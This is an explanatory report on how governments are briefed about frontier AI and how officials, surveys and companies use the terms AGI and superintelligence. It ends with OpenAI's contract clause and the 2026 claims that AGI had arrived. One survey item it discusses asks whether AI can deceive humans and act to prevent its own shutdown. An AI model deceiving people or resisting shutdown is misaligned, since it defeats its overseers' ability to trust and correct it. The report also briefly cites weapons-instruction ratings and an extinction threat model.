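# Briefing governments on frontier AI, and what officials and the public understand by AGI, superintelligence and singularity

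## What the words mean in the field, and how officials are briefed

Governments learn about the most advanced AI systems largely from people outside government: the companies that build them, the scientists who study them, and campaigners who want to slow or stop their development. These groups share a few terms, mainly "frontier AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence", but they do not all use them the same way.

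An official might hear "AGI" from three visitors in one week, each meaning something different. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used the term since 2018 for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A university scientist may mean something closer to Stanford HAI's glossary entry, *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, which stresses the ability to learn and to handle novel situations. A campaigner may care less about exactly where the human level lies than about what comes after it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat AI that beats people at most cognitive tasks as a stage on the way to something far more capable, which they expect by default to end in human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt.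 An official who records all three conversations as "AGI is coming" will mix a claim about the labour market with one about how machines learn and one about human survival.

The same problem arises in law. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American for its article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that no regulation could fit every definition of AGI at once.

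### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post on the phrase's history, traces it to 2018, when newspapers and a trade magazine used it for advanced research, often when writing about China. A second meaning came in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, applied the term to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks.

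That definition spread quickly. By September 2023 the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the new name in almost the same words. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who writes on responsible AI, complained that ministers had let the industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term. The uses from 2018 suggest he was wrong about the coinage. He had a stronger case about the agenda, since OpenAI published the paper on its own site and a few of the paper's authors came from the company, although most worked elsewhere.

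The two meanings diverge over time. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a definition based on risk would come to include models far behind the state of the art. Two experts who agree on every fact about a three-year-old model can therefore disagree on whether it is a frontier model. Lawmakers have also introduced other terms. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists "dual-use foundation models" and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" among the alternatives, and any law that uses one of them must define it.

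### AGI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference. He argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for nuclear deterrence to contain. He defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

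The term spread separately from Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a title. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel had doubts about that name as well, because no real system is totally general and nobody has a wholly clear idea of what intelligence is. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Officials now hear the phrase as a threshold, but its promoters chose it as the least bad of several book titles and did not design it to be tested.

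Some researchers disliked the term AGI from the start. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the label was pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was doing frivolous work. Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who denies that general intelligence exists, called AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

The meaning of AGI has also narrowed since 1997, when Gubrud's definition included running a mine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that as robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions dropped physical tasks and kept only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. METR's *AGI*, a short explainer from a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including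 projects that take months.

### Superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He added that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

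AGI is therefore roughly a match for people, and superintelligence is far beyond the best of them. Writers for official audiences do not always distinguish the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as one thing that greatly exceeds human ability in every useful domain. An officer who learned the terms there would take a company's claim to be close to AGI as a claim to be close to overwhelming superiority. Gubrud made an argument in 1997 that links the two: a machine that merely equalled a human mind would probably surpass it in practice, because it would not tire, would have direct access to databases, and would not need twenty years of schooling for each new copy. That is a reason to expect a short step from AGI to superintelligence, but they still need separate terms.

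The singularity, in the field's usage, is the point at which AI that improves AI would make change too fast for anyone to foresee.

### Three kinds of criterion for AGI

Definitions of AGI rest on one or more of three criteria: matching human cognition, doing economically valuable work, and learning new skills.

The most developed version of the cognitive criterion is a scheme that Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, summarises it (language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers checked it). The scheme divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychologists' tests to score an AI model against a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored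 27 percent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the critical gaps. The validity of these scores depends on the underlying theory of intelligence, which some cognitive scientists reject. Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told Scientific American that tests of general intelligence are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions.

OpenAI's definition is the best-known example of the economic criterion. It appeals to governments, which have to plan for jobs and production, but Sarma and colleagues note that it does not specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". Other definitions of this type set the bar anywhere from the typical worker in most professions to the best human expert at virtually every cognitive task. METR also lists a purely financial threshold of $100 billion in profits.

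The third criterion, learning, addresses a concern about using exams to judge models. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much else, but Mitchell objects that a model with the same score may be reproducing its training data, so the score does not show that it can do what the person can. That objection would not apply to a system that picks up unfamiliar skills, but it is hard to say which skills should count. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a graded scale in 2023 that takes account of learning new skills, but they did not specify the tasks, or how many a system must master to count as general.

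Suppose a system does most office work at expert level when given full instructions, but remembers nothing from one day to the next. It might pass the economic test, because an employer can repeat the instructions each morning. It would lose marks for memory on the cognitive test and do badly on the learning test. A system that can quickly learn anything, but is slower and more expensive than a hired worker, would get the opposite results. Assessments of real systems have differed in a similar way. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4, and the DeepMind group classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI". GPT-4 later scored about a quarter of the way to AGI on the cognitive test. These findings don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

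Forecasts depend even more on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, and labour to be fully automated by 2116. Changing the question within one survey moved the forecast by 69 years. Sarma and colleagues, who report these figures, also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed, and when it visibly changes society. An official who hears "AGI by 2030" needs to know which of these the speaker means.

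### The routes by which officials learn about capabilities

The most formal way to brief legislators is a public hearing, where they can call witnesses. Much other briefing happens in private. In closed-door briefings, officials or their staff can ask the presenter blunter questions than they would on camera. Classified briefings admit only people with security clearance, so they can cover intelligence on foreign programmes. Developers sometimes give officials a preview of an unreleased model, or demonstrate a model performing a task live.

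Some governments have built their own sources of knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models. Scientific panels review published research for governments, as the International AI Safety Report has done since January 2025. Campaigners also seek meetings with officials. Barnett and Scher describe how one such group, MIRI, turned from technical research towards policy and communications from mid-2023.

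| Route | Who controls the content | What record exists |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | The committee picks witnesses and questions; witnesses write their own statements | Public transcript or recording |
| Closed-door briefing | The presenter, within what the hosts ask for | No public record, though participants may talk afterwards |
| Classified briefing | Usually the agency that holds the secrets | Secret, if there is one |
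| Preview of an unreleased model | The developer | Whatever the developer or the officials choose to disclose |
| Demonstration | Whoever picks the task | Sometimes a film of the run, rarely of failed attempts |
| Government test institute | The institute designs the tests; the developer grants early access | Public reports on some tests; the rest stays confidential |
| Scientific panel | The panel's authors | Public report with references |
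| Campaigners' meeting | The campaigners | The campaign's own account; a lobbying register may list the meeting |

The most vivid ways of briefing officials tend to leave the least record. A successful demonstration shows that a model can do something once, but not how often it succeeds, and nobody outside the room can check afterwards. Panels publish reports that anyone can read, but they are slow. The first International AI Safety Report needed two updates before the end of 2025 because capabilities had advanced too fast for an annual cycle.

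### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and system cards

Speakers on all these routes use three kinds of technical evidence. The first is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, much like a standard exam, which lets people compare models. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates the scores.

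A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, run by its developer or an outside body. It usually starts from a particular concern, such as whether the model can break into a computer network, and the testers may give the model tools and repeated attempts. A success shows that the model has the capability under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, since it might have succeeded with better tools or instructions.

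A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model, the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied, normally at release. It is often the most detailed public account of a new model, and the company that sells the model decides what to include. Others often repeat figures from system cards. METR, for example, writes that raters preferred the latest models' instructions for chemical and biological weapons to experts' instructions 72 percent of the time, citing OpenAI's September 2024 card for its o1 model. That figure measures the quality of written instructions, but someone who hears it in a briefing, without the card, could easily think it measures how much easier such weapons have become to build.

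### Five questions about a briefing

Briefings differ so much in form that comparing them takes a common set of questions:

1. Who spoke, and what did the speaker stand to gain? A company may want customers, lighter rules or rules that burden its rivals, a campaigner wants a particular policy, and a test institute needs continued access to models.
2. In what words? It matters whether the speaker said "AGI" or "superintelligence", and whether a definition came with the word.
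3. On what evidence? A benchmark score, an evaluation, a demonstration and a personal forecast deserve different amounts of trust.
4. What did the audience understand? The best evidence is what officials themselves said or wrote afterwards.
5. What did officials then do? Policy uptake can be a speech, a signature, a bill, an order or a budget line.

The fourth question is usually the hardest to answer, because few people test an audience after a briefing and politicians seldom volunteer that they were confused. The answer to the fifth can be misleading, because a bill that follows a briefing may already have been in draft for months, and a legislator who already wanted it has good reason to cite the briefing as the cause.

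## What people outside the field understand by AGI: surveys and wording experiments

Pollsters and researchers have also tested whether people beyond briefing audiences know the terms. The simplest test was at NeurIPS, the world's biggest gathering of AI researchers, in late 2024. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, had claimed to friends that even there half the people would not know what AGI is. He stopped 38 strangers in the conference hall and asked them what the letters stand for. According to his blog post *My hobby*, 24 of them (63 percent) could tell him.

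Most of the others looked confused. A few guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and Gao also heard "Amazon general intelligence". The "generative" guess is sensible, because "generative AI" was by then the usual name for systems like ChatGPT that produce text and images. It is also the more damaging mistake, since it confuses a machine that may not exist yet with a product people already have. An official who made it in a briefing would hear a warning about AGI as a remark about better chatbots.

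The sample is too small and haphazard to support a precise figure. Even if the 38 had been drawn at random, the true share of attendees who knew could be anywhere from a little under half to roughly three quarters, a range that only just includes Gao's original guess of a half. He also asked only what the letters stand for. Some attendees may know the idea of a human-level machine under another name, and others may be able to expand the abbreviation without knowing what a machine would have to do to qualify. The poll does show that the abbreviation was not common knowledge even in a crowd with a professional interest in AI, but it provides no direct evidence about the general public. After some early attempts at stopping people elsewhere, Gao expected the share outside the field who knew to "round down to 0%", and he polled Americans on other questions instead.

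Surveys in this area measure three different things, which reports often conflate. Some ask whether people have heard a term, and others ask whether people can say what it means. Most describe a machine and ask for an opinion of it, which respondents can give without having heard the term.

### Having heard of AI and being able to explain it

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, 96 percent of US adults said they had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who said they had heard or read a lot rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in 2026. The 2026 figure is not quite comparable with the earlier ones because Pew dropped a short introduction from the question that year.

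The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) defined AI for respondents as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", then asked how much they felt they knew about it. In March 2026, 45 percent said a great deal or a good amount, compared with 47 percent in April 2025. By this measure, at least, Americans felt no better informed after a year of heavy news coverage.

Both of those polls rely on people's own reports. A poll that tests their knowledge gets a lower number. On 7 April 2026 YouGov asked Americans what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). Thirty-four percent got it right, 48 percent were unsure, and about 18 percent chose something else. Among people who use AI every day, 41 percent were right. Taylor Lorenz, who discussed the result for YouGov, objected that nobody needs to know what the letters stand for to use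 such a system or understand its purpose. That objection is fair, and it also applies to Gao's question. But people who don't know what "LLM" stands for have probably still used one, whereas there is no agreed example of AGI to help them understand the term.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?*, a 2024 paper on the use of surveys in AI research and governance, includes a pilot questionnaire with a question that separates recognition from understanding. Respondents can say that they have heard of "Artificial Intelligence" and feel confident explaining it to an expert, that they have heard of it but do not feel confident, or that they have not heard of it. Pollsters could easily ask the same question about "AGI" or "superintelligence". It would still measure confidence, which can be misplaced, so a careful pollster would then ask respondents to define the term in their own words.

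The most ambitious test of knowledge among these surveys covers what AI systems can do, which may matter more to a briefer than vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published this survey of 2,000 US adults, carried out between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Many respondents recognised that AI can recommend films and products and that it cannot feel genuine emotion or run a successful company. Just under half gave the right answer on whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer did on whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Overall, three in five fell into a middle band of knowledge.

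The institute decided which answers counted as correct. Researchers disagree about when a false output counts as deception, and a respondent who says "no" may know about the behaviour but object to the word. The item about running a company will also go out of date, since its answer reflects what the institute took to be true in autumn 2025. The scores are therefore better evidence of how far the public agreed with the institute about AI than of how much the public knew. Measuring that agreement is still useful, because officials often hear the campaigners' view.

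### Opinions of a machine that the question describes

Polls on AGI usually define the term, because many respondents would otherwise not know what they were being asked about. YouGov did so when it surveyed 2,082 adults in Britain online from 1 to 4 December 2023, weighting the sample to represent the population. Its write-up defined AGI as an AI that can do any intellectual task a human or an animal can. Forty-three percent thought human-level AI would make society worse, and 26 percent thought it would make society better. Half expected it to be good for businesses, while 57 percent expected it to be bad for workers.

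The same poll asked how comfortable people were with AI at three levels of intelligence. Forty-seven percent were comfortable with an AI less intelligent than the average person, 37 percent with one at human level and 26 percent with one more intelligent. Discomfort rose from 38 to 50 to 60 percent. These differences are large for a sample of this size, and changing the description of the AI produced them. Some of the effect may come from the format, since people who see options arranged in order tend to grade their answers to match.

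YouGov's write-up calls the top level "superintelligence", but defines it as being more intelligent than the average human, which many humans are. Bostrom's superintelligence is far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. The 60 percent were uneasy about something much weaker, and the poll did not measure how they would have felt about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The examples for the bottom level are also dated. YouGov gave ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, as examples of AI less intelligent than the average person, which was natural in 2023. A respondent in 2026 might well put the current ChatGPT on a different level, and would then give a different answer without any change of attitude.

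Campaigners can often use the finding that 63 percent of American voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI. Sixteen percent disagreed and 21 percent did not know. YouGov ran that poll too, surveying 1,118 voters, probably in September 2023, for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours proactive regulation. Many readers learned of the figure through the press, and PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* shows how coverage can change a definition. The article first describes the question as being about "delaying" superintelligence, then reports agreement that regulation should actively prevent it, and its opening adds that people want to stop it from "ever being achieved". A voter could easily support a delay and oppose a permanent ban. The article also says that superintelligence means AGI, "specifically".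 A legislator who learned of the poll there would conclude that nearly two thirds of voters want a law against human-level AI.

Some pollsters avoid terms such as AGI and describe the technology instead. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports on a question put to 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Respondents read that some experts wanted a temporary halt to work on "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until regulation was stronger. About 67 percent were in favour and 16 percent opposed. The description is easy to understand, but the question is not neutral. It attributes the proposal to experts, presents the pause as temporary, gives a condition for ending it and leaves out opposing views, all of which make it easier to say yes. The result is decent evidence that the idea sounds reasonable to most people when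 they first hear it, and weaker evidence that they would still support a pause after hearing what its downsides might be.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey on "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three quarters of respondents wanted strong regulation of AI development. Majorities also thought that the benefits were good reasons to develop such systems and that the risks were good reasons not to. The institute's summary says that most people do not support developing "human-level" AI until it can be proven safe and controllable. The change from "expert-level" to "human-level" is easy to miss, but the two terms differ roughly as much as a heart surgeon's ability differs from an ordinary adult's.

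Gao also ran his own polls, through a commercial service whose terms forbid him to name it. In mid-2025, only 25 percent of Americans thought that superhuman AI, as he described it, would ever be possible. About half a year later, 35 percent did. Yet 75 percent called building superintelligent AI a bad idea, and 6 percent called it a good one. Unless the samples were very different, a large share of those who opposed building it were not convinced that it could exist. Their opposition may reflect a general distaste or a view of the companies involved. It is hard to read as a considered position on policy, and it might change in either direction if they came to believe that superintelligent AI was coming.

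| Poll | What the question described | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Human-level AI | 2,082 adults in Great Britain, December 2023 | 43% worse for society, 26% better |
| YouGov | AI more intelligent than the average human | The same | 60% uncomfortable, 26% comfortable |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, as told by PC Gamer | Regulation that aims to prevent superintelligence | 1,118 US voters, probably September 2023 | 63% agree, 16% disagree |
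| Verasight | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| *My hobby* | Building superintelligent AI | US online panel | 75% bad idea, 6% good idea |

In every row of the table, more people are wary than keen, and that seems safe to tell an official. The sizes of the majorities can't be compared, because the questions range from feeling uncomfortable to wanting a pause or a ban, and the kind of AI described also varies. None of the polls tested a definition based on economic value, such as OpenAI's. That wording would presumably make answers more worried, since it brings job losses into the question and 57 percent of Britons already expect AGI to be bad for workers. Researchers' forecasts moved by decades when the question changed from tasks to occupations, and there is no reason to think the public is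 less sensitive to wording.

### Experiments that change only the words

Comparing polls can suggest that wording matters, but it cannot isolate the effect of wording because the polls also differ in their samples, dates and questions. Experiments isolate that effect by randomly assigning people to groups that see different words and keeping everything else the same.

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns algorithmic decision-making systems, ordinary software that makes or supports decisions about people, for instance by ranking job applicants. Journalists, policymakers and researchers variously call these systems algorithms, computer programs or artificial intelligence. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) expected the choice of term to affect what properties people attribute to a system, how they evaluate it in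 use, and whether one study's findings can be replicated by another that uses a different word. In two studies, they found that terminology changed lay people's perceptions of a system, including how complex it seemed, and their evaluations of it, including how much they trusted it.

This matters for briefings because the words tested were far milder than "superintelligence". If "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" leave people with different impressions of the same software, "AGI" and "smarter-than-human AI" probably leave them with different impressions too. That is only an inference, because Langer and colleagues' labels all referred to systems that exist, and participants could draw on some experience of computers when they judged them. The effect could be quite different in size, or even direction, for a machine that people know mainly from films.

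*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) draws on AIMS, a US survey whose questions switch between "AI", "AI systems", "LLMs", "chatbots" and "robots/AIs". The paper argues that this mixture makes the research more robust, because there are many technologies and many ways of thinking about them. That is reasonable if the aim is to find attitudes that hold across the whole field, since the quirks of any single word should partly cancel out. It works less well for questions about a specific policy. The paper also studies what predicts support for banning certain advanced AI technologies, and a respondent who pictures a walking robot has a different ban in mind from one who pictures a chatbot. Researchers can't separate the two afterwards unless the wording varies at random between respondents.

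Gao's polling offers a rough comparison for terms closer to AGI. He asked a second version of his question in which the AI was "recursively self improving", meaning that it repeatedly improves its own design. Twelve percent thought building it was a good idea and 69 percent a bad one, against 6 and 75 percent for superintelligent AI. People in the field would not expect self-improving AI to be the more popular of the two, since they usually explain superintelligence as the result of self-improvement. "Self-improving" may have pleasant associations from everyday life, or the gap may come from chance or a difference between the two groups of respondents. Gao warns that wording can have huge effects. In another of his questions, support for a world of plenty fell from 51 to 38 percent when he replaced robots doing the unwanted work with goods conjured up by magic.

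A proper test of the terms in briefings would need people to read something longer than a poll question. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a suitable design. Its participants answer a survey about AI, read a briefing packet and then answer again, which shows how each person's views change. Four of the five packets describe one of two types of AI system in either plain language or anthropomorphic language, which treats the system as if it were a person. The fifth, which the researchers call "Doomsday", collects articles about severe risks to society. Before and after reading, participants also describe a conversation between a human and a chatbot in their own words. This can reveal whether they have picked up a packet's way of talking even if their stated opinions don't change.

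The same procedure would measure the effect of the term "AGI" itself if the anthropomorphic and plain packets were replaced with one that uses "AGI" and one that uses "AI that matches people at most mental work". The experiment would still need an alarming packet for comparison, because a briefing on superintelligence usually introduces a new word and a frightening argument together, and either could worry the audience.

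### Officials and readers of policy reports

Tests of what legislators and officials understand by these terms are much harder to find than tests of the public. Most of the evidence about legislators and officials comes from interviews, hearings and written comments. These can show that confusion exists, but not how common it is.

*Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, a transcript that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs put online, apparently from late 2023, is one of the more direct sources on how officials understand AGI. Chahal, a researcher on OpenAI's geopolitics team, was comparing how the governments of the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Netherlands saw the risks of AI. National strategy documents were too uneven to compare, so the project put the same questions to officials in each country. Chahal told Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital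 minister, that everyone saw AGI very differently. Some took it to mean AI that assists humans across a range of tasks and is not an entity in itself, while others meant a general-purpose intelligence comparable to a human being.

The gap between those answers is wider than most disagreements within the field. OpenAI's definition requires high autonomy and better-than-human performance, so the officials who described an assistant were describing something OpenAI would not call AGI. They could have agreed to prepare for AGI while believing they already had it.

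Tang gave a third answer: AGI was a spectrum, like the growth of a child's intelligence from birth to eighteen, and GPT-4 had already crossed the threshold for anyone who insisted on one. Tang therefore saw no point in using the term as a threshold and preferred to keep saying "AI". Tang was a minister who had followed the research closely and discussed extinction risks openly at work, and described a "normal policymaker" as someone without such connections. Tang had moved away from the usual meaning of "AGI" through familiarity with the subject, so a briefer who assumed that only ignorance leads officials to understand the term differently would have misjudged Tang.

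American senators also encountered differing definitions of AGI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, notes that the term has no precise definition and gives Google's version alongside OpenAI's. Google describes AGI as a type of AI that "aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain". Taken literally, this definition depends on what the builders are trying to do, so a project would qualify from its first day, however badly it worked. OpenAI's definition depends on what the system achieves. A senator using Google's definition could reasonably say that AGI research had been going on for decades, but under OpenAI's the same senator would still be waiting for a system that qualified.

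In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for a report on governing generative AI. They published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments from a range of disciplines and sectors. The comments showed confusion between the terms "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "AGI", even though the commenters had time to read carefully. The commenters are not a representative sample, but they are probably better informed than most people who will have to apply the resulting law, which makes their confusion more worrying.

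The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), has a section of clarifications and defines all three terms. It treats frontier models as the most capable foundation models and names eight examples from March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The report borrows the International AI Safety Report's definition of AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

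Frontier models already exist, while the report treats AGI as an "uncertain variable". How people understand "frontier AI" affects what they expect of a law. Someone who takes it to mean "AGI" will think that California wants to regulate a machine nobody has built, and may dismiss the effort as science fiction. Someone who takes it to mean "foundation model" will expect the rules to cover a small firm using an old model.

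Even careful authors can switch from one term to another. Newsom's request was about generative AI, but the working group took it to be mainly about frontier models. The report says that the public is divided over "increasingly powerful AI", but its evidence is a 2023 survey about generative AI, in which 48 percent of 1,500 Californians were worried or pessimistic and 38 percent were optimistic or excited.

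## Claims that AGI has arrived, and why definitions give different answers

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more precise definition of AGI than survey respondents do, because for several years valuable commercial rights depended on whether AGI had arrived.

### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide whether it had, according to press reports recounted by Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. But Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract that depends on when AGI arrives needs something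 more concrete.

OpenAI and Microsoft apparently defined AGI by profit in an undisclosed 2023 agreement, whose terms The Information, a technology publication, reported in December 2024. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This threshold is closer to a repayment condition than to a definition of intelligence. It protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI could pay its investors in full. A company could reach it with a popular product that no researcher would call generally intelligent, or build a system that outperforms most workers and still miss it because rivals sold something similar for less. The word "able" also left room for argument, since a board might claim that a system could earn the money long before the money came in.

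By 2025 the clause was straining the partnership. Goldman (2025) writes in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove it and had considered walking away from the deal. She also cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. If that report is right, some people at OpenAI thought a clearer measure of AI progress could hurt the company commercially.

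Under a new agreement in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed.

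Two months later the clause seems to have disappeared. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that it is gone. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

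Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have required OpenAI to go before a panel and put its largest partner's rights at stake. Since the change in April 2026, an OpenAI executive can say that AGI is here without any known contractual effect.

### The retreat from the word in 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Around the same time, he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". That summer, he called it "not a super-useful term" on CNBC.

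Others retreated too. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. David Sacks, the US government's AI czar, called AGI overhyped. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had never liked the term and spoke instead of "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive by 2027. Meta and Microsoft chose the grander terms "personal superintelligence" and "humanist superintelligence", which raised their stated goals without settling what AGI meant.

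Goldman attributes much of this to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August 2025 and which disappointed many people who had expected a breakthrough. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told her that dropping the term helped companies avoid regulation while they kept building more powerful models. He thought it smarter for them to discuss AGI "in private with their investors". Tegmark campaigns for regulation, which gives him a reason to see it that way. But disappointment with GPT-5 can't fully explain the change, because Altman was already complaining about the term seven months before the release.

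The change of vocabulary was a poor guide to the technology and the companies' plans. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies were still explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human. An official who thought the new caution meant progress had stalled would have been badly prepared for 2026.

### The claims of 2026

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had proposed that AI would count as AGI if it could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value, and Huang was answering his question about whether that might happen within five to 20 years. Huang said it was possible now, then added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building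 Nvidia at zero.

In his full answer, Huang said an AI system might briefly create a valuable business but could not build a great company. Headlines reported only the claim about AGI. Kahn notes that few researchers accept Fridman's test, because it is much narrower than the usual definitions. A system could pass it with one app that happened to succeed and still be useless at most other jobs.

The second round of claims began on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", but that it was not unreasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". He also said, in remarks quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that people who later looked back for the moment AGI was created might choose this model. In an interview he said he personally thought "we're there". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6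 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not make the claim in its launch materials.

Huang then declared that "AGI has arrived", this time without Fridman's test. Brockman shared the statement and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". That wording makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since evidence against any one model leaves the other two. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he calls this an attempted takeover of a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Both executives also had a commercial interest in the claim, since Brockman's company was launching the model and Huang's makes the chips that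 such models run on.

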